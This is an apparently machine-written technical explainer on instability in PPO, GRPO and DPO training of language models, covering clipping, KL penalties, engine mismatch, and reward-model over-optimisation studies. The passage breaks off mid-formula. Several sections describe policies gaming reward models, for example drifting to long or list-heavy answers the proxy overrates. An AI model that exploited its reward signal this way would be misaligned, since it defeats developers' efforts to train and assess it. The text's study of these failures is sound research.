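# Instability of PPO and DPO in large language models, and the effect of model size

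## How PPO and DPO train a language model, and what instability means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. To produce a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network first on ordinary text and then, usually, on example answers. They later train it on judgements of its own output, such as people's preferences between two answers or a numerical reward for a single answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are the two classic methods for this later stage.

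In both PPO and DPO, a slightly wrong learning rate, reward or computed probability can push a model into long or repetitive answers over hundreds of updates, or ruin it within a few dozen. It is still unclear whether this instability is harder to prevent in larger models, because they also tend to write longer responses, use sparse architectures and generate text in low-precision arithmetic, each of which can cause instability by itself.

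Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that PPO comes from, uses the word *policy* for whatever picks the actions. Here the policy is the language model, with the symbol $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

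Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and track how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

### One training step of PPO

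In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. The policy in their robot experiments was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a large language model. When PPO trains a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

At the start of a step, the current policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. This policy is called $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the rest of the step.

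The score can come from a *reward model*, a second network that is often a copy of the language model with a single numerical output. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code with tests, developers can use the result of the check as a *verifiable reward* instead of training a reward model.

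From this score PPO for language models subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, gives the reward at token $t$ as

$$r_t = r_\varphi(x, y_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model and $\beta$ the KL coefficient. The reward model usually scores only the last token, so before the end of the response the penalty is all there is.

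One score for a whole response leaves open which tokens earned it. PPO handles this with another network, the *value model* or critic $V$, which predicts from a partial response $s_t$ the reward still to come. The method compares each prediction with the next one,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up these differences to get the *advantage* of token $t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

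Suppose $V$ is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, with no reward at that token and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Then $\delta_t$ is 0.3, which means the value model estimates that the token improved the response, and the token's advantage will tend to be positive. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much later $\delta$ terms count in the sum. When $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just $\delta_t$, so it relies on the value model's next prediction to stand in for all later rewards. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the later predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the reward actually received from that token onward minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in the value model therefore affect the update more when $\lambda$ is low.

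The update itself depends on the *importance ratio*, the probability of a token under the policy now divided by its probability when the old policy generated it, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

For a token that had probability 0.10, with a clip range $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a positive advantage means the gradient raises the probability up to 0.12. The gradient then vanishes because the clipped term no longer changes. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability and vanishes at 0.08. Updates on other tokens may already have raised the probability to 0.15 despite the negative advantage. In that case, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the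 probability back down.

PPO's objective is designed to let developers take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large updates. They compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task. With clipping at $\epsilon$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average scores were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. So having a limit mattered far more than its exact value, at least for tiny networks that control simulated robots.

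Clipping is also a weaker brake than it looks. As Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out, every policy beyond the upper limit gets the same value of the clipped term, so the best policy by this objective may lie well outside the range. Nothing pulls the ratio back. (Whether a limit on the ratio of one sampled token is the right limit for a vocabulary as large as a language model's is a separate dispute, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, opened.)

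### GRPO: PPO without a value model

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to get rid of it. For each prompt the old policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of every token in response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

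The importance ratio and the clipping are unchanged. The KL penalty is now a separate term in the objective, $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, rather than part of the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a rare outcome in the group an advantage of large magnitude. Suppose the group has 64 responses and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 32 are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If 63 are correct, each correct response gets about +0.13 and the wrong one gets about −7.9, so a single mistake by the checker on an easy prompt can have a large effect on the update. If all 64 are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

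Much of the recent evidence on PPO comes from GRPO runs, which don't train a critic. Qi and colleagues define PPO by its clipped ratio, however the advantages are produced, so GRPO counts as PPO under their definition. They describe training critics for language models as expensive and often noisy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, leaves value models out of its analysis because the team had found no general and scalable way to get reliable ones. Findings from GRPO runs about ratios, clipping and stale responses should carry over to PPO with a critic, since that part of the objective is identical, but these runs provide no evidence on how critics fail.

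### What the settings do

The learning rate scales every change to the parameters. Lian used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at two learning rates. Accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level at the higher rate than at the lower one, $10^{-6}$, but it also fluctuated more, and the model's output lost variety sooner.

The clip range sets how far a token's probability may move, relative to its starting value, before its gradient vanishes. A value of 0.2 is common, and it is the default in the PPO code for language models in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That code also records the *clip fraction*, the share of tokens whose probability ratio has left the range. A rising clip fraction means updates are moving further from the policy that generated the responses.

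The batch size is the number of responses the policy writes before training on them, and the mini-batch size is the number used in each gradient step. The number of mini-batches per batch affects stability. If the software splits a batch into eight mini-batches and goes through them once, the eighth gradient step uses responses from a policy that is seven updates old. This gap is called *policy staleness*. *DeepSeekMath* avoided it by making only one update after each round of sampling, with a batch size of 1,024 and 64 responses to each question. With one update, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed (apart from rounding errors), so the clip range has no effect.

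The KL coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If it is too low, the policy can drift to text that the reward model cannot judge, and if it is too high, the policy cannot learn much. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. In Lian's GRPO runs on an arithmetic game, 0.04 clearly reduced accuracy, 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best results, and lower values brought no further gain. The two set-ups differ in model, task and group size, so comparing them doesn't show an effect of model size, but it does give a reason not to copy a coefficient from one run to another. Some developers now set $\beta$ to zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves the penalty out on the grounds that its effect is often negligible or harmful for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. Leaving it out is easier to defend for these tasks than in preference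 training, because a checker that compares final answers does not become unreliable on unfamiliar text in the way a reward model does.

GRPO adds another setting, the group size, which is the number of responses sampled for each prompt. Lian found that four responses per prompt worked clearly better than two, and eight only marginally better than four. Larger groups made the objective less noisy but required generating more responses. The experiments used one small model and a single training task, so they are more useful for seeing how each setting affects training than for choosing values.

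### DPO: the same objective as a classification loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that PPO pursues in preference training, high reward at a small distance from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

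$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability that people prefer one response to another, in terms of the policy and the reference alone. Fitting it to a dataset of preferred responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$ gives the DPO loss:

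$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat{r}(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the *implicit reward* of a response $y$. A DPO run therefore needs no separate reward model or value model, and it generates no text. It also has no clip range, but the developer still chooses $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

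A small $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference, as in PPO, although in the loss $\beta$ multiplies a difference and looks like a mere scale factor. Suppose fitting the data requires 90% confidence that $y_w$ is the better response. The two implicit rewards must then differ by $\log 9$, about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ must be 81 times what they were under the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must be about 3.5 billion times as high. That is less extreme than it sounds for responses of several hundred tokens, since each token contributes a small factor.

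The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighted by $\sigma(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w))$. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin gets almost no weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate. They presented DPO as a stable method that needs little tuning, based on experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, an effect called *likelihood displacement*.

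### Two engines, and two kinds of model

PPO and GRPO spend much of their time generating text. Generation produces one token at a time, while training processes whole responses at once and computes gradients, so the two need different optimisations. Developers therefore use an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang to generate the responses and a separate training engine such as Megatron or FSDP to update the model. Each engine holds a copy of the same parameters.

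The two engines do not compute quite the same probabilities. As Zheng and colleagues explain, each uses its own low-level routines for speed, and these give slightly different results for the same input. Even a single inference engine may give different results for the same text, because developers often switch off the routines that would make the output independent of what else is in the batch. The mismatch gets into PPO through the importance ratio. With $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the old policy as the inference engine computes it, the ratio for a token is

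$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the *training–inference mismatch*, and $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is policy staleness. Both should be 1 for a fresh response. An error of 0.1% is harmless at a single token, but the ratio of a whole response is a product over its tokens. If 10,000 such errors all raised the ratio, they would multiply it by about 22,000. This shows why response length matters, although it is a worst case because real errors partly cancel.

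Staleness depends partly on how the training system is designed. In asynchronous systems, which keep generating responses while the trainer updates the model, parts of one response may come from different versions of the policy. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such systems limit staleness and weight each token by its ratio. The mismatch, by contrast, exists even when the training and inference engines have exactly the same parameters. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) notes that users interact only with the inference engine's policy, so an update that improves the training engine's policy may not improve the deployed model.

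A model's architecture can enlarge these errors. In a *dense* model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a component called the router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which researchers use in many stability experiments, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it. But the router makes a discrete choice, so when two experts are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference between the engines can send the same token through different parameters.

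### Over-optimisation, drift and collapse

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when the reward and the benchmark scores rise steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. Training can be unstable in quite different ways, and papers don't name them consistently.

*Over-optimisation* means that the training reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The training curves can look normal while this happens. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Over-optimisation can be detected by comparing a score that plays no part in training, such as a held-out benchmark or human judgements, with the training reward or the KL divergence from the reference model.

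DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related losses, at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data, then declined while the divergence kept rising. The exact position of the peak is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 was standing in for human readers. The DPO loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate, so a developer who watched only those numbers would have missed the peak.

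*Drift* is a slow, persistent change in how the policy writes. Developers track it through the KL divergence from the reference, the entropy, and the average response length, which is the easiest to see. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested several interventions against growing length in PPO, including a high KL coefficient, but the responses were still always longer than the model's responses before PPO.

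*Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, which falls to 0.17 if one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a proxy for the variety of solutions the model can sample. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes both *entropy collapse*, where the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early and stops exploring, and *entropy explosion*, where randomness overwhelms the learning signal. It warns that methods used to fix entropy collapse can cause entropy explosion.

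Entropy collapse is often just drift, and the model may keep working or even improving. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, although stronger entropy collapse went with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. Lian got lower accuracy from PPO after adding an entropy bonus, a term that rewards variety. Any successful run has to move away from its starting point, so a drifting curve doesn't prove failure, but it is a reason to look at the responses. Drift does sometimes end in failure. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tracked KL divergence and perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own text) in PPO runs and found that both climbed steadily, even under settings that looked stable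 for a while. The paper interprets this as a sign that longer training would still end in what it calls pattern collapse.

In large runs, the most important kind of *collapse* is a sharp loss of performance from which the run does not recover by itself. It appears as a sudden fall in the reward and the benchmark scores, and the *gradient norm*, the overall size of an update's gradient, helps to identify the kind of collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a collapse in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model during its fifth round of training. Entropy crashed to 0.69 by step 4, and step 20 was a single very large update, with a loss 5.7 times as large as the worst of the previous round. From step 21 to step 70 the model was no longer learning, with a policy loss of exactly zero and a gradient norm of about 0.003, down from about 0.15. The paper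 labels the first twenty steps "over-optimization", but its evidence for them is an entropy crash and one very large update, with no sign of a reward that rises as quality falls. The label matters because stopping earlier or improving the reward can counter over-optimisation but does little about an update that is too large.

In the same run, each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL divergence measured only how far the policy had moved since the last restart. The policy could move further from the original model without this being measured.

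How early developers can detect instability depends on what they record. According to *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), the gap between the two engines' probabilities often becomes abnormal before entropy and gradient norm do. Appearing first doesn't make the gap the cause of the instability, but the paper suggests it may be closer to the cause than the other two signals. Measuring it requires only the probabilities that both engines can compute for the same responses. DPO has no equivalent measurement because no engine generates responses during training.

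## Errors in the reward model: OpenAI's gold-reward experiments

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and a policy trained to maximise the scores will exploit the mistakes. Measuring the damage with human judges is expensive, because they would have to rate responses at many points in many training runs. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

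The policies were GPT-3 models, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. Gao and colleagues optimised them with PPO and with *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but the distribution of the selected responses has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original policy's.

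A riddle in the best-of-n experiments, which asked what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how the proxy goes wrong. With ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the correct answer, "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. With 30,000 responses, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, so the experiments only measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's scores.

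### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold curve in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For PPO they fitted

$$R = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

and for best-of-n

$$R = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

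where $R$ is the gain in gold score. The coefficients come from the data, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$. The team found both formulas by trial and error, but they also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of about 10. (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the PPO formula to DPO.)

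The PPO formula peaks at $d^* = \exp(\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1)$, so the peak's position depends exponentially on the ratio of the two coefficients. For example, using illustrative numbers rather than experimental ones, if $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.3$, the peak is at a $d$ of about 10.3, or a KL of about 106. Raising $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ by 10%, to 0.33, moves the peak to a $d$ of about 7.6, or a KL of about 58, which is nearly half the original KL. In the best-of-n formula, the same 10% change lowers the KL at the peak by only 17%.

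However, a developer who expected the first curve, got the second and stopped at a KL of 106 would end up with only about 6% less gain than the maximum, because the curve is flat near the top. The gain disappears completely at 2.7 times the $d$ of the peak. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and a run 2.7 times as long as needed to reach the peak would lose all its gain. Under this law, over-optimisation develops slowly enough for a developer to stop in time, unlike the sudden collapses of some large runs.

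With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ for every proxy, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the gold reward therefore peaks higher and further from the initial policy. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues warn in a footnote that this result about the threshold contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up.

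Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but the gold score still rises on average by 80% as much as the proxy score, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy moves to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

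### The KL penalty did not raise the peak

In these experiments, the KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation, worked only as a way of stopping early. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments. They also saw signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is a weak reason to drop the penalty elsewhere.

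### Do larger policies exploit the reward model sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's mistakes faster and so over-optimises more. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies. The 6B policy started from a higher gold score, gained less, and moved a shorter distance in the same number of PPO steps. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. This is direct evidence against the idea that larger policies over-optimise more, but it covers only two policy sizes, and the team described it as a brief exploration.

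Newer experiments with a gold model found a more complicated effect of policy size, which depended on the type of judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using *online DPO*, in which the current policy writes two new responses to each prompt and a judge model chooses between them. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the gold scores of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. The 4B policy peaked near step 320 and the 8B policy near step 130, although the 8B policy reached the highest peak. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher, and the 8B policy was still improving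 at step 450.

These results do not strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL rather than at equal numbers of steps. If an 8B policy reached a given KL in fewer steps, it would peak at an earlier step even if the peak lay at the same KL. Raychev and colleagues could not determine whether this happened because their KL records were smoothed and incompletely documented. Either way, the early peak is a practical problem for a developer who plans a run in steps. It appeared with only one kind of judge, which suggests that the effect of policy size depends on the type of error in the reward.

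The same experiments show limits to how far a gold score can be trusted. When a 4B policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached its highest gold score, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The gold model favoured the verdict-only judge in seven of eight matched settings, but a different, larger model showed no clear preference when Raychev and colleagues used it to compare the best stories from the two kinds of judge. It picked those from the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases.

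### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The argument assumes that the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average, and picking it uses a KL of about $\log N$. The gain therefore cannot grow faster than the square root of the KL budget $K$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others, which limits the gain to about the square root of $\log M$. The lower of the two limits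 applies. In practice, this suggests increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this law that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. However, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when the labels were clean. These results are strong evidence that the highest gold score grows very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence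 for the exact form of that growth.

Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each test prompt from one fixed 4B model, without training a policy. They then either picked the response with the best proxy score or reweighted the responses to imitate the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. Picking one of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of about 8. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit taken from Aouad and colleagues' law would be much too tight for a PPO run. The law also describes the best achievable result, which levels off, and has no term for the decline when a developer optimizes the proxy too far.

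### Reward-model ensembles

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust a score on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

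In best-of-n, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores kept the gold score from falling. In PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble also helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

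The results were less encouraging with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned five reward models from each version. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant answers. Models from the same pretraining run made the same choices more often, including the same mistakes. In best-of-n on summaries, single 3B reward models produced an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. An ensemble of models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one drawn from five runs reached 90%.

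Even the more varied ensembles failed where all their members shared the same error. After PPO against such an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between members is useful for responses close to their training data, but the policy can move so far away that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence. Ensembles are therefore of limited use against drift, because their members are least informative about the responses that the policy reaches last.

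Most developers also cannot afford to pretrain five large reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper options: ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, ensembles of small add-on modules, and averaging the parameters of several models into one. But in the first two, the models share even more of their network than in the fine-tuned ensembles, whose members Eisenstein and colleagues found too similar.

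A developer also has to choose how cautiously to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules of Coste and colleagues from one formula for $k$ scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

They set $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity. When $\beta$ is large, the formula gives the mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is approximately the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this approximation as the default for small ensembles.

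That default can be very inaccurate at the small KL coefficients common in language-model training. Suppose four reward models score a response at 2 and a fifth at −1. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 0.43 and the approximation 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −7.6, far below the lowest of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested none of the rules in training. Caution can also backfire earlier, during offline training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference at that stage, which developers usually assume is safer, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains online.

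### Using the score more carefully

Some newer remedies keep a single reward model and change how the policy update uses its scores. This is especially important for GRPO, because it compares each response with the average of its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 by mistake. The mistake raises the group's average to 9, which turns the good answer's advantage negative (−0.15) and gives the bad one +1.66, so the update discourages a response that the reward model had scored reasonably.

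Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range for each reward rather than a single number, then give responses with wide ranges less weight in the update. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets, with almost no extra computation. Their guarantee for the ranges assumes that new responses resemble those used to calibrate the ranges. The policy's responses gradually move away from the calibration set during training, so the guarantee is weakest late in a run, when over-optimisation is most likely.

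Scores can mislead even when a reward model usually ranks good answers above bad ones. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked two popular reward models to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles winner, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles winner, at −19.3. Both answers are correct, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic. The reward model also scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, above Farah, at −18.8.

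Viswanathan and colleagues propose treating small differences in reward as ties. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, use the spread of the scores to estimate its uncertainty, and group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart. In training runs on instruction following and mathematics, the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the raw ones and often much better. Grouping avoids rewarding the policy for meaningless differences, but it would not remove an error that the reward model makes confidently in every run, such as scoring lists too highly. Correcting that kind of error requires new information about the policy's current responses, which developers can get by collecting new comparisons and updating the reward model between rounds of training.

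## Reward shaping: length penalties and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward, or rescaling it, to steer training. A developer might subtract a small amount for each token to discourage needlessly long answers, or rescale a reward model's scores to between 0 and 1. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists stable learning as one purpose of rescaling or bounding rewards. But the policy can maximise an added term at the expense of the quality the developer wants, much as it over-optimises a reward model.

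### Length penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter model

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often spend thousands of tokens on easy problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied what happens when developers use the reward to shorten this working. They trained one model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses per problem for 1,200 steps. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Only the reward changed between settings. Its general form was

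$$r = c + c\,\alpha f(\ell) - (1-c)\,\beta f(\ell) + r_{\text{format}}$$

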